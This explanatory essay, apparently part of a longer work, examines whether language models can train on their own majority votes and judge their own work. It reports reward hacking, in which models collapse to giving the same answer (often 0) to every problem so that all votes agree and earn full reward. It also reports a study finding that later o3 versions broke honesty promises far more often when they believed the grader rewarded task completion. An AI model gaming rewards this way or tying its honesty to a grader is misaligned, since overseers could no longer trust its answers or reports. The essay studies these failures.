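Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of prolonged voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each problem per vote, and tested it on problems from other competitions. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it trained on. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a copy trained with the correct answers.

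The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell steeply. The reward jumped at the same time, because the model had learned to write a string of almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. All its attempts then agreed, so each received the full voting reward of 1 without the model having to solve the problem.

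*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives the example of a model that had trained on science questions for 846 steps. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do the science, but training on the vote had taught it to disregard the result.

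Other models have collapsed similarly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three models of different sizes declined sharply under majority voting. He et al. found that performance rose and then fell with every intrinsic reward they tested, including confidence. The timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. They suggest using the number of training steps before collapse as a quick measure of how much a model could gain from training with correct answers.

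Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. Another was to take the votes once from the starting model and keep them fixed, so that answering 0 to everything was no longer rewarded. They also trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse for at least three passes through the data.

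The 174 problems with known answers provide an external check, though a very small one. The fixed votes did about as well as the constantly updated ones and were more stable, but they preserve any mistakes that most of the starting model's attempts shared.

Collapse is also less likely when a model trains on very few questions. When a model trained on a competition with only 30 problems, it soon gave the same answer to each problem on almost every attempt. The rewards for that problem were then all equal, and a model learns nothing from constant rewards, so accuracy levelled off but did not fall.

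### When checking is easier than answering

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 works is easy. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Where it exists, a model's judgment of its answer can be more reliable than the answer itself, so the model can learn from that judgment.

Majority voting counts answers without checking them, so it makes little use of the gap. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a common wrong answer is rewarded and becomes more common with each round. It proposes checking answers with an outside tool, whose results can override the majority vote.

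He et al. also tested rewards that come from checking candidate answers. They class these as external because the reward depends on how the problem works, not on the model's confidence. In their experiments, models trained this way kept improving without the collapse they saw with rewards based on confidence and voting. They call the evidence preliminary, and it applies only to problems whose answers are easy to check, as is often the case in mathematics and programming.

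### Judging research proposals

A choice of which research to pursue can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the two factors. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of model-written proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%.

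With so few pairs, random guessing could easily score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored only narrowly above chance and that all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. They think future models could close the gap with researchers, since Fable 5 agreed with the preferred choice on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

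To produce the human standard, ten researchers scored the proposals individually and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. After it, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement further. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

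A model that disagrees with researchers isn't necessarily wrong, since the researchers could be. But some of the models' failures can be identified without relying on human judgments of the proposals. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, models changed the probabilities they gave by up to 25 percentage points, even though the order has nothing to do with which proposal is better. Models also tended to reward a proposal for answering the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

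AI systems can do useful safety research when something else measures the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in other models, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had targeted. The benchmarks could show whether an idea had worked, while a model that reads a proposal in *TASTE* has only its own judgement.

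*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research ideas with what researchers went on to publish. A model could score badly on this by having good ideas that nobody pursued, so experts also rated the ideas without knowing their source. They judged the models' unmatched ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the models had not anticipated. The models' ideas therefore probably differ from the researchers' in more than preference.

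### Learning to side with the grader

Training can also change the standard a model applies. A model that earns rewards for good work may learn to do good work, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards only good work, nobody can tell from the results which it has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

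The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capability, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. So further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making the model dishonest.

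Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preference against someone else's. If the documents had mentioned only the grader's preference, a model inclined to please users might have followed it too, assuming that users shared it. They also instilled the beliefs through training instead of the prompt, because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may infer that it is being tested.

A similar trend appeared in matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership. When neither side was the grader, o3's choices changed comparatively little. Training a different model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

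These results come from programming tasks, and OpenAI did not release the versions of o3 that were tested. They still matter for self-evaluation, because a model like the late version of o3 might grade its own work by predicting what a grader would reward. Its verdicts would look sound as long as the grader rewarded what the developers wanted.

### Why agreement is not proof

The gains from self-training show that a model can draw out a standard it has already learned, but not that the standard is correct. Of the two models that answer a two-option question nine times, one is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A six-to-three split, or any other split, is as likely from one model as from the other, and they differ only in which option tends to win. Someone who saw the votes but did not know the correct option could not tell which model to trust. Collecting 1,000 votes from each model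 instead of nine would almost certainly reveal which option it favours, but not whether that option is correct.

The same applies to confidence, since a 90–10 split gets the same score whichever answer has the majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward cannot contain more information about correctness than the answers used to compute it. Research on when such votes are reliable is still at an early stage, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

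A model can find some of its own mistakes without outside help. If it picks a different proposal when the same proposals are presented in a different order, at least one of its verdicts is unreliable. But passing such tests proves little about whether its verdicts are correct, because a model that answers 0 to everything is perfectly consistent.

Developers can estimate a model's accuracy from a small amount of outside evidence, but not from votes alone, however many there are. A developer who checks 174 randomly chosen answers and finds 80% of them right can be about 95% confident that the model's true accuracy on such questions is between 74% and 86%. The estimate applies only to questions like those in the sample, though, and someone or something has to know the correct answers. Developers would most like to rely on a model's own judgement for questions whose answers nobody knows.
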